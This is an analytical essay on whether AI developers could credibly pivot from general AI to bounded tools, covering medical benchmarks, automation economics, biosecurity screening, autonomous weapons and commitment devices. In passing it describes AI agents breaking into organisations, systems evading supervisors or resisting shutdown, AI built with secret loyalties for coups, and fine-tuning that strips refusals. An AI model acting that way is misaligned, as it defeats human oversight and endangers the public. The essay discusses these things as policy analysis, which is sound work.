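Bounded systems therefore seem best at well-defined steps within research and worst at deciding which step to take next. Zitnik and colleagues describe a division of work in which scientists choose the experiments while AI continually checks the hypotheses against the results and records how the two connect. This would suit Tool AI fairly well, though the AI would need to reason about a broad field over days or months, which would be hard for a narrow system.

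The table could also go out of date. General models overtook the specialised systems in mathematics within about a year, and a general model could eventually learn to predict proteins too. For now, it is easier for a general model to run the specialised program and read the output.

### A medical product with a general model inside

Suleyman's main example of a domain-specific system is Microsoft's diagnostic program, MAI-DxO. He reports that it solved 85% of a series of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors "max out at about 20%". If a narrow medical product can beat doctors by that much, it supports the case for bounded systems.

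In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases into step-by-step exercises. Each began with a short description of the patient, after which the doctor or program could ask questions, order tests at a listed price, or commit to a diagnosis. One language model revealed only the information the participant requested, and another marked the final answer against the published diagnosis.

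MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes a general language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for mistakes, a fourth watches the cost, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The researchers mainly used OpenAI's o3, which solved 78.6% of the cases on its own. The panel added about seven percentage points. The product is therefore narrow, but almost all of its skill comes from a general model that can also discuss poetry or write software.

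The comparison with doctors overstates MAI-DxO's advantage. The 21 doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them consult colleagues, reference works or a search engine. Their 20% score was an average, so some did better. Suleyman's claim that the doctors ordered more expensive tests is true only when they are compared with a cheaper version of MAI-DxO, which solved about 80% of the cases for roughly $2,400 each. The version that solved 85% spent about $7,200 per case, while the doctors spent just under $3,000.

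The cases were also unusual, because they came from a medical journal that selects puzzling ones. Many patients at an ordinary clinic have minor complaints or nothing wrong, and the experiment couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would order needless tests for healthy people or alarm them with a rare diagnosis. It also used only written records, so finding out whether patients get better would require a trial.

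The result still suggests that a company could build a useful medical tool with an existing general model, and o3 is old by the standards of late 2026. If a developer pivoted today and built such products on its current models, patients would lose only the improvements that future general models might bring.

### The value of automating ordinary work

The comparison so far has covered science and medicine, where the case for tools is strongest. But in 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will do more for the economy by taking over ordinary jobs than by speeding up research and development (R&D).

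Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Research by private firms accounted for around 0.2 percentage points of that. By one estimate, public research brought the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explained much of the rest.

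If research tools doubled that contribution from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year and changed nothing else, productivity would grow by 2.3% a year instead of 1.9%. After 30 years, an hour of work would produce about 12% more than it otherwise would. That gain would be worth a lot of money, but Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could make the whole economy grow ten times faster than today, or more.

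They expect this because the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on researchers' labour. They also estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, perhaps five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Some economists credit research with all productivity growth that extra equipment and labour don't explain. Even on that assumption, which Erdil and Barnett consider unsupported, R&D would have only half the effect of labour.

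Their other argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks on a standard list for medical scientists could be done by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The other four involved handling samples, using equipment or directing studies. They argue that by the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it could also do most other people's jobs.

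This second argument is much weaker against tools, since a tool doesn't have to do the whole job. If the 14 tasks took equal time and AI made six of them instantaneous, a scientist would finish the same work 1.75 times as fast. A much larger speedup would require AI to take over other tasks too. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on LessWrong, applies Amdahl's law, which Branwen used for human checkers, to knowledge work in general. Existing estimates of the fraction that has to stay human describe how people spend their time now, which may be far from the minimum. Tool AI would deliberately keep the fraction above that minimum, so the benefit it gives up depends heavily on how low the minimum is, which nobody has measured.

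Erdil and Barnett also concede that a technology that automated all of R&D, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Three extra points would make the economy about 2.4 times as large after 30 years as it would otherwise have been. That is far more than in the example of doubled research, but it requires a system that can do everything a researcher does, which few people would call a tool.

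Both later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to help automate the whole economy. This gives them a commercial stake in their conclusion, though it may equally show that they believed it.

### Weak links

Other economists doubt that even broad automation would pay off quickly. Suppose a product requires two equally important tasks, which people perform at levels a and b, and neither can easily make up for the other. One simple formula for the output is

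output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If a and b are both 1, the output is 1. If a machine becomes 100 times better at the first task, raising a to 100, the output rises to only 1.98. It can never reach 2 while b stays at 1, which makes the second task a weak link.

Jones and Tonetti build weak links into a model of an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in the model speeds up slowly. In one draft of their paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

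If they are right, a country that chose tools over broad automation would give up less in the next few decades than Erdil and Barnett suggest. In the longer run, however, a bounded system that always waits for a person would permanently keep a weak link that AGI might eventually remove.

### What counts as a benefit

Advocates of Tool AI have a more basic reply to Erdil and Barnett, which is that replacing workers is what the advocates want to avoid. Aguirre fears that wages would collapse once machines could do every part of a job, and Suleyman wants AI to "support and grow human roles, not take them away". Erdil and Barnett themselves expect automation to displace workers on a large scale and disrupt society well before it transforms medicine. They disagree with Aguirre about whether the extra output is worth that disruption.

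The share of AGI's benefit that tools could deliver depends on this judgement. Let w be the weight that someone gives to research and health, and 1 − w the weight they give to the output from automating ordinary work. If tools deliver a share r of AGI's benefits in research and health, and a share l of those from ordinary work, their overall share is

w × r + (1 − w) × l

Suppose tools could deliver 80% of the first and 30% of the second. Both figures are guesses, and they are the same in every row below.

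| What someone counts | w | Share that tools deliver |
|---|---|---|
| All output, weighted by Erdil and Barnett's estimate of past growth | 0.2 | 40% |
| Health and knowledge at well above their market value | 0.7 | 65% |
| Only health and knowledge | 1 | 80% |

So two readers could agree about what any machine can do and still disagree about whether bounded systems could deliver "most of the benefits". Someone who counted mass unemployment as a harm of AGI could even conclude that tools were better overall.

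There are good reasons to put w above 0.2. National accounts record what people pay for a medicine, but a cured patient may value the extra years far more. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* makes this point about a cure for cancer. The post itself adds that research may matter more for national power than for growth, because research includes chip design, cyber operations and weapons. Governments might then want research tools especially for the fields where Aguirre would least like to see rapid progress.

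The post also argues that science tolerates mistakes better than many jobs do, since one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. This helps the case for tools in particular. A program that suggests ten compounds can save a chemist months even if nine are useless, though the same error rate would be unacceptable in surgery.

Tools could also do ordinary work. Aguirre's broader definition includes narrow agents such as driverless cars, and the Foresight Institute's scenario for 2035 includes fleets of robots. Erdil and Barnett's argument requires AI to spread throughout the economy, but it doesn't require one system that can do every job. Many separate systems, each confined to one kind of work, could in principle produce much of the same output, as in Drexler's model of AI services. They would also displace many of the same workers, so an advocate of bounded systems can't claim all of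 this output while promising that people will keep their jobs. Developers would also have to build and maintain a separate system for each of thousands of occupations, while a single general agent might learn most of them.

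## What dangers bounded systems would leave

A pivot to bounded systems would do more to keep AI under human control than to stop people from using it for harm. Aguirre accepts this about his own proposal. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he asks whether people could manage powerful tools and answers "a clear...maybe".

### Where each danger comes from

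*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system with little autonomy can still help a user do harm, and that a single action can have grave consequences even if the system doesn't run for long or plan in sophisticated ways. How much a pivot would help therefore depends on whether a danger comes from autonomy, generality, or capability in one domain. A bounded system usually keeps the last of these.

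| Danger | What it mainly depends on | Likely effect of a pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Autonomy, made worse by generality and capability | Large reduction |
| Deliberate misuse | Capability in one domain, though generality helps unskilled users | Less help from general assistants, but possibly better specialised tools |
| Concentration of power | Capability that few people can use, and autonomy where machines replace soldiers or officials | Partial reduction |
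| Job loss | Capability at the tasks in a job, with generality deciding how many jobs it affects at once | Slower loss |
| Over-reliance on wrong answers | Errors that users don't notice | Little change, or an increase as people use more tools |

A passive system can't act to evade its supervisors, and a narrow agent has few ways to do so. A trading program might lose a fortune before anyone stops it, but it can't write software to prevent its own shutdown. The agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 were both general and autonomous, and a pivot would end work on systems that combine the two.

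AI can cause job loss without full autonomy or full generality. Suppose a tool doubles what each translator can produce, and lower prices raise demand for translation by half. Employers then need 1.5 / 2 = 75% as many translators, even if a person still approves every page. Generality matters more for the translators who lose their jobs, because a general system may also be able to do the jobs they would move into. Even if nobody builds AGI, Aguirre thinks widespread hardship is likely without some form of universal income or assets, and he wants society to place more value on work that is hard to automate.

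A tool can also do harm by being wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The program was already narrow and passive, so a pivot to bounded systems would not prevent failures like this. Bounded systems still have an advantage, because a hospital can measure how often a program fails at a single job before relying on it.

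### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from large collections of biological sequences, such as those of proteins, and can propose new ones. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), they already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy. They are a good test of the case for tools because most are narrow and a scientist has to act on their output, yet the same knowledge can serve a harmful purpose. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that software for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules.

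Rules designed for AGI would hardly affect these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets out tiers similar to Aguirre's, under which AlphaFold would need only a safety audit by national authorities before release. Limits on computation wouldn't affect AlphaFold, because by Aguirre's estimate it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

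Many such models are already circulating. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Developers had released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which appears to draw on the same analysis, states that 23% of the best tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. That would be about 13 of the 57, with only eight open source, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

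A design is still far from a weapon, because somebody has to make it and test it. General models may matter more at this stage than specialised design models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but says larger studies are needed to confirm this. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. A specialised design model is most useful to people who already have laboratory skills, while a general assistant can help people who lack them.

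A pivot would therefore reduce one part of the biological risk and might increase another. General assistants would stop improving, but the company would have chips and talented researchers to spare, and medicine would be an obvious field to move them to. The resulting models would probably be better at designing proteins, including harmful ones.

### How DNA screening has responded

Laboratories commonly order the DNA for a new protein from a synthesis company. Many of these companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. AI can weaken this check by redesigning a harmful sequence so that it no longer resembles those in the databases but might still have the same function.

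Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this on a computer in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got past the screening software. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the researchers worked with four synthesis companies to test and improve the software. GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

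This is encouraging, since the defenders found the weakness themselves and repaired much of it. But the variants were only computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins. All were versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre considers it a significant future challenge to predict which entirely new proteins might be harmful.

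The US government has since made screening stricter. On 5 November 2026 it issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders using software that a federal agency has tested, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

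Private laboratories and companies that take no federal money fall outside it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, calls the industry's voluntary screening "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from competitors that screen. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers generally. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman have signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening.

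American rules could also spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to the United States. But screening is only one measure among many, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 (2026) cites in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

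### Software flaws and autonomous weapons

A program that only found flaws in software would be both narrow and passive. It would produce a list of weaknesses, which the software's owner could repair and an intruder could exploit. The danger comes almost entirely from the program's capability in that one domain.

Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos, a general model. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the company delayed the model's general release in April 2026 and first gave it to selected corporations so that they could develop defences. The developer of a narrow flaw-finder could do the same. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that rival companies, and eventually open models, will catch up, which would allow smaller and less expert groups to attack important systems. A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before then.

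Autonomous weapons are agents, but they don't have to be general. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines them as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A company could give up general AI and still build such a weapon. Aguirre's standard of meaningful human control would exclude many of them, but it does so by restricting autonomy, not generality.

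Governments have found even this restriction hard to agree on. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called the previous month for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark complained that states were content to keep talking "for the 14th year". This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects governments to license military tools.

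Bounded systems can still be dangerous when a person has to make the final decision. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) discusses Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has reportedly used to help identify targets in Gaza. Both systems support human decisions and are not themselves autonomous weapons, but campaigners warn that operators of such systems can come to approve recommendations automatically, without real control over the decision. The same over-reliance can occur in hospitals, but there is far less chance to correct a mistake in military targeting.

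### Holding people responsible

Advocates of Tool AI reply that people cause these dangers, so the law can hold responsible those who built the tool, sold it or chose to use it. FLI wants AI developers to prove that their products are safe before release, as makers of cars and medicines must. It cites American nuclear plants, which it says can operate only if experts approve a study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Aguirre also wants strong restrictions on releasing dangerous tools to the public, comparable to those on details of explosives and nuclear technology.

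Ordinary product regulation would suit the sepsis program well. Its maker is known, hospitals can count its mistakes, and a regulator could order its withdrawal. Such regulation would work less well for a biological design model that a university team released for free. The team may have little money to pay damages, and withdrawing the model wouldn't remove existing copies. Aguirre's proposed strict liability wouldn't apply, because he aims it at AGI.

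Finding the culprit also takes time. If somebody released a pathogen and the number of infections doubled every five days, one infection would become about 4,000 in two months. Identifying the culprit then would allow a prosecution but wouldn't stop the outbreak. The threat of punishment may not deter everyone, either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, hoped to bring about the end of the world.

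It may be hard to identify who is responsible for a cyberattack. Unlike a criminal, OpenAI had no reason to disguise the origin of the Hugging Face break-in, yet it took days to connect the break-in with its own tests.

The advocates have a stronger case for controls that operate before any harm occurs. DNA screening requires customers to identify themselves before they receive anything, so it can reveal a dangerous buyer in time to act. Governments could similarly restrict the most advanced biological models to qualified researchers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* presents this as one of several options, along with beginning with risk assessments and voluntary guidelines, or preparing society for wide access to such models. A cyberattack needs no physical material from a supplier, so there is no obvious equivalent of a DNA order to inspect. Defense against cyberattacks therefore has to rely more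 on limits on access and quick repairs.

### Obedient tools and their owners

A tool that does exactly what it is told is safe only if its user can be trusted. Bengio's safety theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, and someone could satisfy every condition for keeping AI under human control while using it to oppress other people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists very powerful tool AI as a possible cause of existential disasters that result from human decisions.

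Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. They expect the danger to arise when AI surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, build systems with secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. Davidson et al. also observe that even dictators now depend on other people to fight and to run the government. Those people can refuse orders, which is one of the limits on what a dictator can do.

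A pivot would reduce the first of these threats, because replacing a whole civil service would take general agents, but narrow military robots might still be enough to replace soldiers. Exclusive access would remain dangerous even with passive systems. If one government had a far better tool for designing weapons or finding software flaws, its officials could carry out the tool's recommendations themselves.

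Aguirre answers that AGI would concentrate power even more, either in its owners or in the machines. That is a good reason to prefer tools to AGI, but it doesn't show how to limit the power of the tools' owners. To do that, he suggests developing AI in public and non-profit organisations, spreading ownership of AI companies more widely, and giving people AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. Otherwise, assistants would obey the technology companies that provide them, and he fears the companies will use them to persuade and make money from their customers.

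Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. A narrow tool would be easier to audit than a general agent, because it could act on a secret loyalty in fewer situations. But an audit can't prevent an official from openly using a tool for a bad purpose.

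Publishing the weights would spread power, but it would also let people remove most safeguards, which is why Aguirre opposes it for dangerous models. He also doubts that it would do much to reduce the concentration of power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. Sharing a dangerous tool with a limited number of vetted organisations is a compromise, and Anthropic's early release of Mythos worked roughly this way. The recipients included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which were already very powerful, and Dispatches questions whether such companies have earned that trust.

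## What would make a developer's pivot believable

A developer that announced a pivot would benefit if people believed it, whether or not it was sincere. Regulators might treat it more leniently, rivals might feel less pressure to race, and researchers who worry about AGI might want to work there. An insincere developer could get these benefits while continuing general research in private. A credible signal is an act that such a developer would lose too much by copying.

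### The price of being believed

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in the job market. Employers can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but productive people may find it easier to earn a degree. If so, a degree is evidence of productivity even when the student learned nothing useful, because less productive people wouldn't have found it worth the effort.

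The same reasoning applies to a pivot. Let B be what a developer gains if people believe it, c_S what an act costs a sincere developer, and c_I what it costs an insincere one. The act separates the two when

c_S < B < c_I

Suppose B is $10 billion and the developer considers giving up the chips it leases for training. Ending the lease costs $3 billion in fees. A sincere developer pays nothing more, but an insincere one will later spend $9 billion on replacements at short notice and lose $5 billion in sales while it waits for them. Other acts that it might consider would tell outsiders much less:

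| Act | Cost if sincere | Cost if insincere | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press release | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Both |
| A $5 billion donation to safety research | $5 billion | $5 billion | Both |
| A $12 billion donation | $12 billion | $12 billion | Neither |
| Giving up the chips | $3 billion | $17 billion | Only the sincere developer |

The $5 billion donation costs a sincere developer more than giving up the chips does, but outsiders learn nothing from it, because an insincere developer would also pay $5 billion to gain $10 billion. Outsiders learn more from a step that would cost an insincere developer much more than a sincere one.

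B may also be larger for the insincere developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this problem for the United States, which might want to convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust gives it time to become dominant. Similarly, a developer that expected its rivals to slow down while it trained in secret might value their trust at $20 billion. It would then give up the chips too, so giving them up would no longer show that a developer was sincere.

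In his work on threats and promises between states, Thomas Schelling studied acts that change what someone will do later. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. This works even if the army had secretly hoped to run away, whereas Spence's degree reveals something already true of the applicant. A developer needs some of both, because a company that sincerely announces a pivot today may want something else in five years.

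Patell and Guest describe two reasons why such a guarantee is hard to give. A "power shift" can make a penalty that is large today trivial compared with what a country could gain from powerful AI. A "type shift" is a change in aims, either because new people take charge or the existing ones change their minds. Both apply to companies. A $50 billion penalty would deter a developer that could gain $30 billion by returning to general research, but not one that could gain $200 billion. A new chief executive also might not share the founder's worries.

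Companies are still somewhat easier to bind than states, because courts can make a company pay what it owes and no court has that kind of power over the United States. Patell and Guest also want to restrain a country that already has overwhelmingly powerful AI, while a developer that pivots stops trying to build it.

### Four kinds of cost

Researchers in international relations already knew of two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in when the sender pays and in whether its later conduct affects the bill:

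| | Later conduct makes no difference | Later conduct changes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| The sender pays later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test AI models. A company that makes such a commitment loses some of its reputation only if it breaks it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country benefited. Shareholders might likewise forgive a company that broke a promise not to build AGI if doing so made them richer, whereas a contract with a financial penalty doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval.

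CSET's examples of sunk costs include large investments in facilities for testing AI. Sunk costs work badly as a promise of restraint because money that can't be recovered doesn't affect what the company will prefer to do next. In the earlier example, the cancelled lease was credible only because an insincere developer would have to buy replacement chips, and the $3 billion fee by itself would have proved nothing.

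Instalment costs have the same weakness, though they come later. CSET's example is continuing verification of AI systems. Anthropic incurred an instalment cost when it held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. It couldn't recover the early sales it lost, and the delay suggested that it was willing to lose money to avoid starting a race. But it still went on to become one of the leading frontier developers.

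A reducible cost is one that a company pays up front and partly recovers later by doing what it promised. CSET suggests investing in AI models that are easier to interpret. Patell and Guest discuss a more direct method, in which a country places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its word.

A developer could do this too by depositing, say, $20 billion with an independent trustee, who returns $2 billion at the end of each year if the developer has not resumed general research. If the money would have earned four percentage points more elsewhere, a sincere developer loses about $4.4 billion over ten years. One that resumes after three years forfeits the remaining $14 billion, on top of about $2 billion in lost earnings. With B at $10 billion, only the sincere developer gains by making the deposit.

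However, the deposit shrinks every year, while the reward for returning to AGI may grow. After eight years, the developer would have only $4 billion left to lose. The trustee could instead keep all $20 billion at stake by holding it until the last day, though this would cost the sincere developer about $8 billion.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when high, but only reducible costs did so when low. That is encouraging for a developer that can't afford to waste money. But the experiments concerned international relations, and a rival company might be harder to convince.

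### What the announcement would have to contain

A believable pivot would need several measures, because a determined company could get around any one of them. The measures would also have to convince people with different concerns, such as investors, who want to know what the company will earn, and rivals, who want to know whether they can safely slow down.

| Part of the pivot | Cost to a sincere developer | How easily the developer could reverse it | Who most needs to believe it |
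|---|---|---|---|
| Ending named training runs | Sales of the models they would have produced | Easily, while it keeps its chips and staff | Rivals |
| Giving up or reassigning chips | Cancellation fees, or less income per chip | Within days if reassigned, much more slowly if sold | Rivals and governments |
| Outside custody of weights | Fees, and slower product work | With difficulty, if nobody has kept a copy | Governments |
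| Moving research staff | Resignations and retraining | Easily, unless they leave the company | Staff and rivals |
| Charter and contract terms | Less freedom to respond to events | Depends on who can amend them | Investors and governments |
| Disclosure rights for employees | Some risk to trade secrets | With difficulty, if each contract guarantees them | Staff and governments |
| Conditions for reversal | Delay if it has a good reason to resume | They set the difficulty themselves | All of them |

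Naming a training run gives outsiders something definite to look for. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that it will start pretraining its next model in January. If it cancelled that run, everybody would know what it had given up. But an insincere developer could start the same run under another name, perhaps as a "coding model". A pivot announcement should therefore define the forbidden work by the range of subjects in the training data and by what the finished model can do. It should also cover reinforcement learning and scaffolds.

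The chips are a bigger problem because developers have already agreed to pay for them. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity promised in their contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If it sublet that capacity at 70% of what it pays, it would lose about $11 billion a year. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $475 billion for Anthropic's computing agreements over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel.

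A company that stopped training general systems but kept its leased chips could always restart cheaply, because it would pay almost as much for the chips idle as in use. It could reassign them to bounded systems or to customers of its existing models, which would cost little but convince few rivals. It could also sublet them to universities and hospitals on terms that forbid general training. Subletting them to another frontier developer would partly defeat the purpose of the pivot, since that developer could use them for the training the company had given up.

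Deleting the weights of its general models would be the clearest way for a developer to make its pivot hard to reverse. But revenue from those models pays for the pivot, and toolmakers may need the models to train bounded systems. The developer could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, three custodians, so that any new use would need approval from at least two of them.

Such custody would be difficult. Chips have to hold the decrypted weights in memory while they serve customers, so an engineer could copy the weights unless the custodians also had some control over the data centre. The custodians would have to distinguish between running a model and training it further. They would also need to approve each new version, because a little further training can undo a model's refusals.

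Staff moves are easy to announce and misread. Anthropic has moved capability researchers into safety work that serves its next general model. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that OpenAI is folding its robotics specialists into broader research and product groups. Ryan also mentions a simulation study by Nvidia, in which an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for leading specialised robotics models. Results like these give a company a reason to close its narrow projects.

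A transfer is more convincing when it comes with spending that only a bounded business could recover. If a developer built a $1 billion laboratory to test its drug designs and hired chemists to run it, it might recover the cost by selling medicines, but only if the pivot was sincere. Researchers who joined the company to work on AGI would also know fairly quickly whether the change was real, and some would leave if it was.

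A developer could change its charter to forbid general research, but whoever controls the votes could change it back, so an outsider should have a veto. Anthropic's ownership structure shows that this is legally possible. An independent trust holds a special class of shares that can elect most of the board but carry no claim on profits. A trust or a government could hold a similar share whose only power was to block new general training runs.

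The penalty for breaking such terms has to keep pace with the temptation. Suppose bounded systems make the company worth $1 trillion, and a return to AGI would make it worth $5 trillion. A $50 billion fine would hardly matter. The contract could instead transfer a share s of the company to a public fund, in which case the owners would lose by returning to AGI only if

(1 − s) × $5 trillion < $1 trillion

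This requires a penalty s of more than 80%. A penalty that large would amount to confiscation, and it is hard to imagine investors agreeing to it. If returning to AGI would raise the company's value by only a quarter, a penalty of 20% would be enough. Contracts can therefore hold a developer to its pivot when AGI is worth a little more than the alternative, but are unlikely to when it is worth many times more.

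Disclosure rights might give the best value for money. A developer could write into every employment contract that staff may report any general training run to a named regulator without losing their jobs or shares. This costs an honest company very little. If 200 people had to know about a secret run, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is

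1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With a $50 billion penalty for any violation that came to light, the expected cost of cheating would be about $43 billion. If each person's chance of reporting were only 0.1%, the overall chance would fall to 18% and the expected cost to $9 billion, slightly less than the $10 billion the lie was worth. Colleagues don't decide independently whether to report, and employees with valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet. A company that leaves more of its research to AI also needs fewer people to know about the violation.

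Finally, the company has to say what would allow it to resume AGI research. Aguirre wants people to keep the option of building AGI later, and a promise never to build it would be hard to believe. The terms could require an outside body's consent and a year's public notice. Notice makes cheating less profitable because rivals and legislators would have time to respond. A clause that let the developer resume as soon as a rival got close to AGI would be almost useless, because several rivals are trying to build it.

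If regulators or customers reward some of these measures, other companies may adopt them too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that signals can start such positive feedback loops. This matters because even a well-intentioned company may be unable to afford better practices on its own. Disclosure rights could spread this way before any company is ready to pivot.

### Character.AI and Microsoft

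No frontier developer appears to have announced a pivot between October and December 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower race in September, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched or announced products in early October.

Researchers who leave the big companies are mostly not choosing bounded systems either. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that they and others founded 29 laboratories in two years and raised $23 billion. Safe Superintelligence, the best funded of those Singh describes, has superintelligence as its only product. Conjecture, an AI alignment startup, has investigated a design called Cognitive Emulation that would limit what a system can do and make it reason in ways people can follow. This design is close to what Aguirre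 wants, but Conjecture isn't a frontier developer giving up its old work.

The cases so far resemble a pivot only in some ways. Companies have given up on AGI because they couldn't afford it, described the same work in new words, or paused. A developer that really changed its aim would give up general research it could have continued, with no plan to go back.

Character.AI, a chatbot company founded in 2021, came closest to abandoning AGI. It once promised to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth". In 2025 its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* that the company had given up its founders' aspirations. Futurism reports that it had also moved away from building its own language models, relied more on open ones such as DeepSeek's and Meta's, and now had an "AI entertainment vision".

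Character.AI's announcement was easy to believe because the company had little choice. In 2024 Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that rehired both founders, and Character.AI had always struggled to earn revenue. Training large models was very expensive. The company would have had to do much the same even if it were insincere, so the announcement was better evidence of its finances than of its aims.

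Character.AI's pivot was a commercial retreat. Its products were still chatbots that could talk about almost anything, so they hadn't become bounded, and they now ran on another developer's general model. The company had stopped contributing to progress on general models but still depended on it.

The company has since filed for bankruptcy, according to Forristal's *The AI graveyard*. Families had sued over suicides and self-harm, and its revenue problems predated the change, so it would be a mistake to blame the bankruptcy on giving up AGI. Still, the case gives investors no reason to think that a company that stops building general models will find another way to make money.

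Microsoft had far more choice. In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and proposed "humanist superintelligence", which would favour specific domains and limited autonomy. But the essay also promised everyone an AI companion to help them learn, work and get things done, which is a very general product. It announced a new superintelligence team, said a cluster of new chips was running, and invited engineers to work on the next generation of models.

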